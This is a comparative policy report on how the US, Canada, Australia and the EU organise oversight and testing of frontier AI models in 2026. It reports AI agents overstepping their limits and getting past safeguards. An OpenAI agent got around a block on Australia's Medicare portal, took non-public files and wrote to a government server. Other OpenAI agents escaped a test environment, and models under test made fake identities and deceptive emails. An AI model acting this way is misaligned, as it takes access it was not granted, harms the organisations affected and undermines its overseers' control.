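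The White House says it met the most important deadline. An official told Axios on Monday 3 August that the voluntary framework had been complete by 1 August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Outsiders had no published text to check this claim against, and the official did not say whether the classified test was ready. Campus Technology reported more than a week later that the administration had still not explained when testing would begin (*White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

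There is less evidence about the five duties due on 2 July. The Congressional Research Service's guide, dated a week after that deadline, lists them but does not record whether the agencies had finished any. Agencies may have done some of the work without announcing it, particularly on military networks. The clearinghouse is the best indicator of progress because it needs private companies to join and so would be hard to keep secret.

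### NSPM-11 and the Biden memorandum it replaced

The second document of June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about adoption. It requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay", buy from many suppliers, and adapt commercial or open-source systems where they can. Commanders remain responsible for lawful use, and the agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

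Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Other officials had the same deadline to produce a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a plan for secure computing facilities and a classified annex. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to speed up their purchasing, submit common methods for testing AI systems and start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. The NSA's AI Security Center was to share intelligence with willing developers, help them vet staff and run joint attack exercises with them, to protect their technology from theft.

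The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and any exception can last no more than a year. Under one of those policies, no company may be able to disable or alter, without the government's approval, an AI system that American forces depend on. A company that insisted on keeping that ability could therefore lose its contracts. The June order, by contrast, sets no penalty for releasing a dangerous model without offering it for review.

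The rule makes military sense because an army cannot plan around a system that its supplier might switch off in wartime. But a developer that found a dangerous fault in a model already in military use would need approval before withdrawing it, and the officials giving approval might be reluctant to lose the system. The rule is compatible with the shutdown mechanism proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act, because under both the government would decide when to switch a system off.

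Adopted systems must also be "steerable, and controllable", and agencies must prioritize research on these qualities if money is available. This research could help with the wider danger of losing control of AI. But the memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance, lost data or leaks in AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks on them. This definition is a poor fit for an AI system that works well and attacks someone else, and the term does not appear in any of the published duties.

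NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" the memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 and its associated guidance. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, gives the older memorandum's full title, which names leadership in AI, national security uses, and "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". Biden had made the US AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce centre was then called, the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing. The NSA was to run classified tests of cyber threats, and the Energy Department was to look at nuclear and radiological threats. The idea of classified cyber tests at the NSA therefore predates 2026. The larger change was that the civilian body lost its formal central role in the arrangement, though it kept its agreements with companies.

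Biden's associated guidance also listed forbidden uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. The published text of NSPM-11 has no comparable list, though the classified annex or the updated weapons directive could contain one.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* argues that Biden's memorandum burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military too dependent on single suppliers. It also reports that the Department of War reached agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to use their systems on classified networks. Biden's memorandum was formally still in force at the time, so it did not prevent the department from reaching agreements with several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed. The Electronic Privacy Information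 Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

### A new name and a voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which instructs federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new websites, reports, letters and other non-statutory documents. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, and the new term covers everything in the current legal definition of AI.

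The order gives no agency a safety task. It could still affect later mandates, because the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, must propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the definition of AI. Wiley expects any new definition to affect the laws that authorise NIST's AI standards work and federal research. If the new legal term is broad enough to include spam filters, legislators will need another term to write rules for only the most dangerous systems.

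Trump also signed a voluntary accord that day with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess them, and create a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord also includes protections against unintended access to systems, a clear concern after the summer's break-ins.

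This goes further than the June order in one useful way, because internal controls can apply while a company is still training and testing a model. The June framework concerns models that are nearly ready for release. An auditor with good access might have noticed the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from, or the internet connection that Anthropic left open. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the reported terms do not give the government the results or let it order a correction. Some of the companies were also already taking similar steps.

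Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text states that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the hacking incidents.

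The doubt seems reasonable, because a company that finds a serious problem just before a profitable release has a strong motive to interpret vague commitments in its own favor, and its competitors have the same motive. The accord would be much stronger if the auditors' main findings went to an official who could act on them. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

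### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on his social media platform. He wrote that it would coordinate federal efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He said it would also protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. The announcement put AI leadership first and did not single out a catastrophic risk for the Force to prevent.

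Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, though The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that it has four heads. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is to consult AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) uses "czar" in the popular American sense of a senior official who coordinates a policy across departments.

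Legally, the Force is a task force announced by the president. The June order has a published text with duties and dates that Congress can ask about, but the announcement of the Force specified no powers, actions or oversight, as The News International noted the next day. Even so, the members bring the authority of their own offices. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Bessent is responsible for the clearinghouse under the June order. They can settle disputes between departments and get the president's attention quickly. But coordinating agencies does not give them any power over AI companies that the agencies lack, so the Force could not order a developer to stop a release on this basis alone.

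It was also unclear whether the Force would oversee the companies' accord. The timing suggests that it might, because Trump had promised to name an overseer within days. But he had described a committee of about ten, and the Force has four senior officials. If the Force did oversee the accord, Clayton would be supervising the companies' safety promises while leading an effort to keep those companies ahead of foreign rivals.

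### Security agencies or a civilian lead

The argument for giving the NSA the main role is strongest on hacking. Its staff break into foreign systems and defend American ones, so they can judge whether an AI model's attack would work against a real target. They also know about threats and software flaws that the government keeps secret. A civilian tester without that knowledge might dismiss a model's discovery as minor when it would let an attacker into an important system.

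Security agencies are also used to handling dangerous material, which has become more useful since governments learned that their own tests can go wrong. Nolan reports that during evaluations in July, the British AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards. An agency that keeps classified networks separate from the internet should be good at containing such tests, but it could still fail, as OpenAI did when it wrongly believed its agents were contained.

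There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold score. Campus Technology notes that a detailed public test of offensive hacking could show criminals how to evaluate and improve their own systems. A published threshold might also encourage a developer to train a model to score just below it. These reasons apply much less to the framework's rules on who may take part, how officials will protect a company's secrets, or what happens after a bad result.

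The White House does not claim that those rules are classified. The official who announced the framework's completion told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) also distinguishes the secret test from the framework, which is unclassified but unpublished. The administration had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

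People who otherwise want different policies have objected to the silence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable federal rules, complained that only technology companies knew what was in the "rulebook". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Smaller developers told Nolan they worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models to open ones the government had never reviewed. That fear may be exaggerated, but small companies cannot judge it without seeing the terms, while three of their largest competitors commented on the draft.

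Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, concludes that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her bill would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led framework. Congress's intelligence committees can still question the NSA about classified work in private. But few other members of Congress would hear the answers, and the scientists outside government who might spot a mistake in the test would not hear them at all.

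The test could plausibly contain errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already hold security clearances and do not take developers' money. This would be a good way to catch technical mistakes without publishing the test, but it would be less effective against institutional bias because the centres would work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

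The NSA's other work could create such bias. Because the agency breaks into foreign systems, it may see an exceptional hacking model as a valuable tool as well as a threat. NSPM-11 also instructs the national security agencies to get the best models into use without delay. If a model found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the NSA might want to exploit it before telling the manufacturer. A civilian agency would have no use for the flaw, although it has its own conflicts, such as the Commerce centre's duty to help American companies.

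The narrow remit is another reason not to give security agencies the whole task. The NSA has no special expertise in pathogens, and a classified cyber score would not help a hospital or a vaccine manufacturer decide what to prepare for. Biden's memorandum divided the work better, assigning cyber testing to the NSA, other threats to the relevant specialists, and dealings with developers to a civilian institute. In 2026 that institute was too small and unstable to lead without more money and a permanent director. This makes the choice of the NSA easier to understand, since it could start work immediately and new models were arriving every few weeks.

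## Canada and Australia: adoption plans with a small safety institute

Canada and Australia had fewer options than the United States, which could choose between a civilian institute and large security agencies when it decided who should examine frontier models. Most of the leading developers are foreign, and neither country has a testing programme on the scale of Britain's. Both governments built their AI plans around economic growth and AI adoption, relied on general laws to deal with most harms, and each set up a small institute to study the risks of advanced models. Australia began to change this design in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal.

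### Canada's first C$50 million

In its April 2024 budget, Canada announced C$2.4 billion for AI. This included C$2 billion for computing capacity and C$50 million, about 2% of the total, for a safety institute (Cass-Beggs, 2024, *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*).

The C$50 million was meant to last five years, at C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within the federal industry department, without a statute of its own. It supports outside research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and works with the government's National Research Council. It also joined the Alignment Project run by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Funding research and joining other countries' projects is a sensible use of such a small budget, but it leaves little money for testing models every few weeks.

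Cass-Beggs, who directs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank, had asked for two bodies. One was the institute, which he wanted to be scientifically independent, with strong leadership, a narrow research agenda and privileged access to public computing. The other was a counterpart at the centre of government that would turn the institute's research into policy and bring together public safety, national security, innovation and foreign affairs. This counterpart may matter more, because an institute without powers depends on others to act on a bad result.

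### AI for All

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a strategy called AI for All on 4 June 2026. The central claim of *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) is that "adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians". The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. Protecting Canadians is the first of six pillars, but the reasoning is largely commercial: people who think AI is dangerous won't use it. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and the strategy treats low trust as one of the main constraints on adoption.

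This reasoning can still justify funding for useful safety work, but it favours dangers that ordinary users notice, such as deepfakes, unsafe chatbots and misuse of personal data.

The new money follows the 2024 pattern. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* puts the total at C$2.3 billion and lists increases for three existing programmes: the Compute Access Fund, the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative and the safety institute. The other three sums in the table come from the strategy itself.

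| Programme | Money |
|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund, which helps firms pay for computing | C$700m |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | C$500m |
| AI projects to improve health | C$200m |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m |
| Creative Technology Program, for artists who use AI | C$50m |
| CanCode, which teaches digital skills to children | C$30m |

The institute's share is again about 2%. BetaKit describes the institute's C$50 million as a top-up, which would bring the two announcements to C$100 million and fits the government's promise to "expand the capabilities" of the institute. But the money may not all be new, because Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) notes that the strategy mixes new measures with ones already announced. In the strategy's safety chapter, the government does not say what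 period the money covers or what the institute did with the first C$50 million.

The strategy gives the institute three tasks, which are to track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models", but no power to demand access to a model. Under a separate action, "Canada" will work with frontier companies and international partners to protect citizens and critical systems from cyber and national security threats from advanced AI. This action has no lead department, budget or deadline, although other actions in the same list name the institute and the Standards Council of Canada. The chapter does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI. It supports monitoring and reporting AI incidents, but assigns nobody to receive the reports and contains no plan for a crisis.

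Canada's earlier bill to regulate AI lapsed in January 2025. Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, points out that the government plans no AI-specific regulation and will rely on new privacy and online safety laws. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had complained that the previous government "over-indexed" on regulation. The government's own release, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), calls security and safety "paramount". That is hard to reconcile with a 2% share of the funding and an unassigned national security task, even though laws cost less than supercomputers.

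The government turned more towards extreme risks in September. An Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all", and Solomon replied that solutions existed (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). Two weeks later, he discussed an international safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Carney had already raised the subject with other leaders (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). In October, Canada renewed its AI security partnership with Britain (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

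International rules would help Canada more than a national law alone, since most of the relevant companies are in other countries. But such rules need agreement from other governments, whereas Canada could act alone to create the central body that Cass-Beggs proposed.

### Australia's National AI Plan

Australia's Labor government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Ayres, the industry minister, listed its three goals as capturing the opportunities, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe, in that order. The first covers investment and local AI capability, and the second covers adoption, skills and public services.

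The Australian government stopped work on ten planned mandatory guardrails for AI when it released the new plan, as Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended relying on existing laws that apply to any technology instead of mandatory guardrails, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The commission was concerned that new rules would discourage innovation.

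Australia opted for an AI Safety Institute instead of the guardrails, with A$29.9 million in funding (AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released*), or about US$19.8 million (Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan*, 2025). ARM Hub (2025), a Brisbane technology centre for manufacturers, lists the institute alongside more than A$460 million in existing AI programmes, which makes safety about 6% of the combined sum. That share is higher than Canada's 2%, but the two totals count different things, and existing programmes are a poor guide to new priorities.

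If Canada's second C$50 million is new money, the two countries have announced around US$90 million in total, a little more than the British institute was due to receive in a single year under its 2025 plan.

The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter, requires the institute to deal with "upstream" risks, which lie in a model's abilities and how a company builds it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses it. The institute will monitor and test models, publish research and advise ministers and regulators. Regulators keep responsibility for harms in their own fields and report gaps in the law to the institute, which cannot close them itself.

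| Harm or risk | Who deals with it under the plan |
|---|---|
| Unsafe or misleading AI products | Existing consumer law, which the Treasury has reviewed |
| Deepfakes and other online abuse | Industry codes under the Online Safety Act 2021, and criminal law |
| Faulty AI in medical devices | Therapeutic Goods Administration |
| Poor use of AI in banking and insurance | The prudential and securities regulators, through guidance |
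| Misuse of personal data and creative work | Attorney-General and the Attorney-General's Department |
| The most serious security risks, including where AI meets synthetic biology | Home Affairs as policy lead, with intelligence agencies and police |
| Major AI incidents | No AI lead; the general crisis framework applies |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | "National security agencies", with foreign partners |

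The first rows describe much firmer arrangements than the last. Medical software, for example, has an identified regulator that can take a product off the market. For AGI, the plan mentions a "future prospect" and a group of agencies in a passage about international cooperation, but it specifies no lead agency, task or funding. Home Affairs has a better-defined role coordinating a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, though the chapter gives no budget for this work. Loss of control does not appear under that name.

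The two plans compare as follows on the six questions:

| Question | Canada, June 2026 | Australia, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | The institute for research and testing; nobody named for national security threats from advanced AI | The institute for testing and advice; regulators in their own fields; Home Affairs for security policy |
| Legal basis | Institute set up by administrative decision | The same for the institute; regulators have statutes |
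| Powers | None to demand a model | None for the institute to demand a model; regulators keep theirs |
| Money | C$50m in 2024 and C$50m in 2026 | A$29.9m for the institute |
| Named threats | Cyber and national security threats, deepfakes, disinformation | AI-enabled crime, cyber threats, disinformation, synthetic biology, AGI |
| Answerable to | The minister responsible for AI | The industry minister; other ministers for their regulators |

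Australia's plan is clearer than Canada's about who does what, mainly because it relies on existing regulators. No one in either country has the task of stopping a dangerous model.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

An incident soon occurred that did not fit the Australian arrangements. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes public health insurance statistics. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When the site blocked the agent, it got around the block, took public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence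 that the agent had reached medical records.

OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took five more days to inform the national cyber security centre. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticised OpenAI's slow and informal disclosure. It also found that Australia's procedures worked for malicious hacking but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so nobody considered its wider policy implications early on. The problem was unassigned responsibility more than a lack of technical skill,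 because each agency could deal with its own part but none was responsible for working out what the incident meant for the government as a whole.

In its 2025 plan, the government left major AI incidents to the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework and promised only to "consider" how AI harms fitted into it. The framework assigns responsibility to agencies by type of hazard. This is reasonable when AI is one of several causes of a disaster. For example, doctors would treat an epidemic in much the same way whether or not AI had helped to make the virus. The framework works less well when the government has to contain an AI system itself, because officials must first decide which type of hazard it is. The review asked the agencies responsible for each crisis plan to examine how AI might change their hazard and to report by the end of 2026.

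### Why a small country might rely on others

The first argument for the original design is that existing law covers most harms. The Treasury's review found that Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for other goods. Existing regulators also know their industries, so a medicines regulator will usually judge a diagnostic program better than a general AI office could. Relying on them also spares companies two overlapping sets of rules. The Australian Government (2026) repeated this position in its April reply to a Senate committee, calling established laws the foundation for dealing with AI risks.

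Australia's small budget is another argument against repeating British tests. The whole A$29.9 million would cover about three months of the British institute's 2025 budget. A much smaller team running the same tests would probably learn little, while the money could go further on research or local defences. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes Home Affairs advice that government bodies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, and should first fix long-neglected security basics. This advice is sound, and following it would also protect against human hackers.

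Canada and Australia also share information with allies. Both belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members test models jointly, and to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of all five countries warned that AI-powered attacks might be only months away, an assessment Canada and Australia could not easily have produced alone (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026).

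The warning came four days after OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, but the Australian government did not learn of the entry for another eleven weeks. Allies could not have included it in the warning because only OpenAI knew about it.

### Gaps between regulators, and models held abroad

Critics of Australia's reliance on existing laws can now point to the breach involving an experimental OpenAI agent. The agent was not a consumer product or a medical device in Australia, and it was not acting for a criminal. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The claim that existing laws cover most harms may still be true by number of cases, but it is much weaker for catastrophic risk, where a rare case that nobody planned for could do most of the damage.

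The institute could not have found the model in advance either. It had no right to examine systems that OpenAI used internally, and a developer with few staff in Australia has little reason to offer that access. Relying on British or American results would not have helped, because both countries' testing bodies also need developers' consent, and the American one had stopped publishing its evaluations by August. A government that relies on its allies' testing is therefore subject to the same weaknesses and has less say in fixing them.

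There is also local work that no ally will do. A British test can establish that a model is good at hacking, but not whether it would get into Services Australia's Medicare portal. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) described gaps in Australia's cyber defences and oversight, and experts called for stronger regulation. Closing the gaps in cyber defences mostly means replacing old systems and reducing the number that anyone can reach from the internet, as the review recommended.

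There is a good case for relying on others to supply general knowledge about models and to deal with ordinary harms. But a government should still make someone responsible for receiving warnings, coordinating a response and deciding whether to act, because these jobs cost little and an ally cannot do them.

### What Australians asked for

Several proposals had anticipated the problem. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a set of expert recommendations on Australian security bills, called for a national assessment of all major hazards, including future risks from AI. It also recommended that the government name "AI crises" in the explanatory text of the law, alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires. That change would have been easy to make, and although it would not have created a response team, it might have prompted an agency to ask who would lead one.

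In November 2024, a Senate committee on adopting AI recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses, but the government declined to follow that recommendation in its April 2026 reply. When ministers announced the institute, campaigners called it a "great start" in Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), but warned that its success would depend on its leadership and on a focused mission. The warning about focus was apt, because an institute responsible for both upstream risks and downstream harms could easily spend its A$29.9 million on the more familiar harms.

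The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia could specialise in helping to verify that countries and companies keep to international limits on AI, which will fail without such checks. This is a better plan for a small institute than copying the British one on a smaller scale. However, it would require access that companies and large powers might refuse.

Albanese had begun to centralise AI policy before he knew of the breach. In a speech on 15 July, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026), he set up an Office of AI in his own department and promised mandatory national standards. Most of the detail was about data centres, energy, water and artists' rights. He left national security to the defence and home affairs ministers and said the government would not "try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a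 new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI on 20 August, so members of both houses could question the new arrangements.

### The planned regulator

On 10 November the government went much further by announcing a dedicated AI safety regulator, which would enforce the new standards against any frontier company that wanted to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls both during development and after release, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the regulator could penalise a company that refused independent checks of its models, which the AI Safety Institute would carry out.

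If Parliament passes it, this would supply most of what the 2025 plan lacked. The government had said in July that it expected to legislate the standards early in 2027. The reporting rule would directly address the twelve-week silence, and the controls on development would cover the kind of internal model that entered the portal. Ministers also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including that agencies consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing it.

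Enforcement will be harder. British ministers feared that companies would withhold their models from a country that required tests, and Australia is a smaller market. Albanese believes that Australia's land and energy give it bargaining power, because developers need somewhere to put data centres. The review also recommends attracting frontier companies' research and safety work to Australia "to maximise leverage". Local staff and assets would make it easier to fine a company, but fining it could also put those local jobs at risk.

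The institute is the weaker half of the plan. Ministers funded it to monitor, test and advise, but it would now have to produce assessments that a regulator could use as the basis for a penalty and that a company's lawyers would contest. The review asks the institute only to consider what capacity it needs. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the people who would do the testing, "Where are those people in the plan?" Neither Information Age nor the Associated Press reports any new money for them.

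## The European Union's AI Office: a mandate set in law

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and part of that law applies to the developers of the most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these developers through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand their documents, examine their models, restrict sales and impose fines.

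The Commission set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024, so a later Commission could reorganise or dissolve it. The Office's powers are more secure, because the Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. The Commission would keep those duties and powers if the Office disappeared, and removing them would take new EU legislation. The British institute and the American centre have no comparable protection.

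### Systemic risk and the models that carry it

The Act calls large-scale danger from general-purpose models "systemic risk". The risk must come specifically from the models' most advanced capabilities and be able to spread widely through the products that use them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is broader than catastrophic risk, since a model that undermined fundamental rights across Europe could pose a systemic risk without causing a disaster.

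A voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, makes the term more concrete. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control over AI systems
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four and adds threats to fundamental rights. The code also treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The EU's list is much wider than the one in Trump's June 2026 order, which names only cyberattack.

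To decide which models carry systemic risk, the Act starts with a measure of computing. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of its online edition of the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from), and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

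6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is just below the threshold. But fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data also count under Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. If those took another 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply. According to Recital 112, the developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it.

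A public threshold lets a company know before training whether its model will exceed it, unlike the secret cyber test at the US National Security Agency. However, the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Neither step would cover a biological model too specialised to count as "general-purpose", because these duties apply only to models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

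Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test their models, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the models and the machines that hold them against cyberattack. Developers can use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Those that reject it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the duties.

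### From a request for documents to a fine

Providers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission can act before or after opening formal proceedings, and it has five main powers.

1. **Requesting information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for a developer's required safety documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.
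2. **Evaluating the model.** Article 92 lets the Office test a model when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand source code, model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the same access as the company's employees. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests.
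3. **Requiring corrections.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
4. **Restricting the market.** The same article lets the Commission restrict a model's availability or have the company withdraw or recall it. In urgent cases, the procedural rules let it block a model before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely on the first evidence.
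5. **Imposing a fine.** Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, including a refusal to provide information or access. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The British institute most obviously lacks the AI Office's power to evaluate models. According to The Next Web, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June 2026. Two months later, the Commission could have demanded access. The article quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who pointed out that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". The Commission could therefore fine a company for doing so without proving that its model was dangerous.

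The power to require safety corrections is slower to use because, as Article 93 is worded, the Commission must first evaluate the model. If documents alone revealed a serious weakness, the Commission could start work on a fine or restrict the model, but it could not yet request specific measures against the risk. A recall would also have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

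The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million.

The maximum for this developer is €600 million, or about eleven days of sales, because that is more than €15 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Using the preceding year's turnover favours companies that are growing quickly. If this developer's sales doubled to €40 billion the following year, the maximum would be 1.5% of that year's turnover.

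Losing the European market could cost the developer much more than the maximum fine. If a fifth of its €20 billion in sales came from the EU, a year's exclusion would remove €4 billion, nearly seven times as much as the fine. Exclusion would also deprive European businesses and hospitals of the model. The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was worried about this kind of loss when he rejected compulsory tests. The Commission would probably reserve exclusion for a grave danger or a company that refused to cooperate.

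Political pressure could make the Commission even more cautious. The Next Web reports that Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The Commission both decides whether to punish an American AI company and negotiates trade for the EU, so it has to deal with any retaliation. A regulator outside the Commission would face less of this conflict, though it might have less influence in a dispute with Washington.

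### Forty people for model safety

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the months before its enforcement powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. By August, Forkast put the total at roughly 165.

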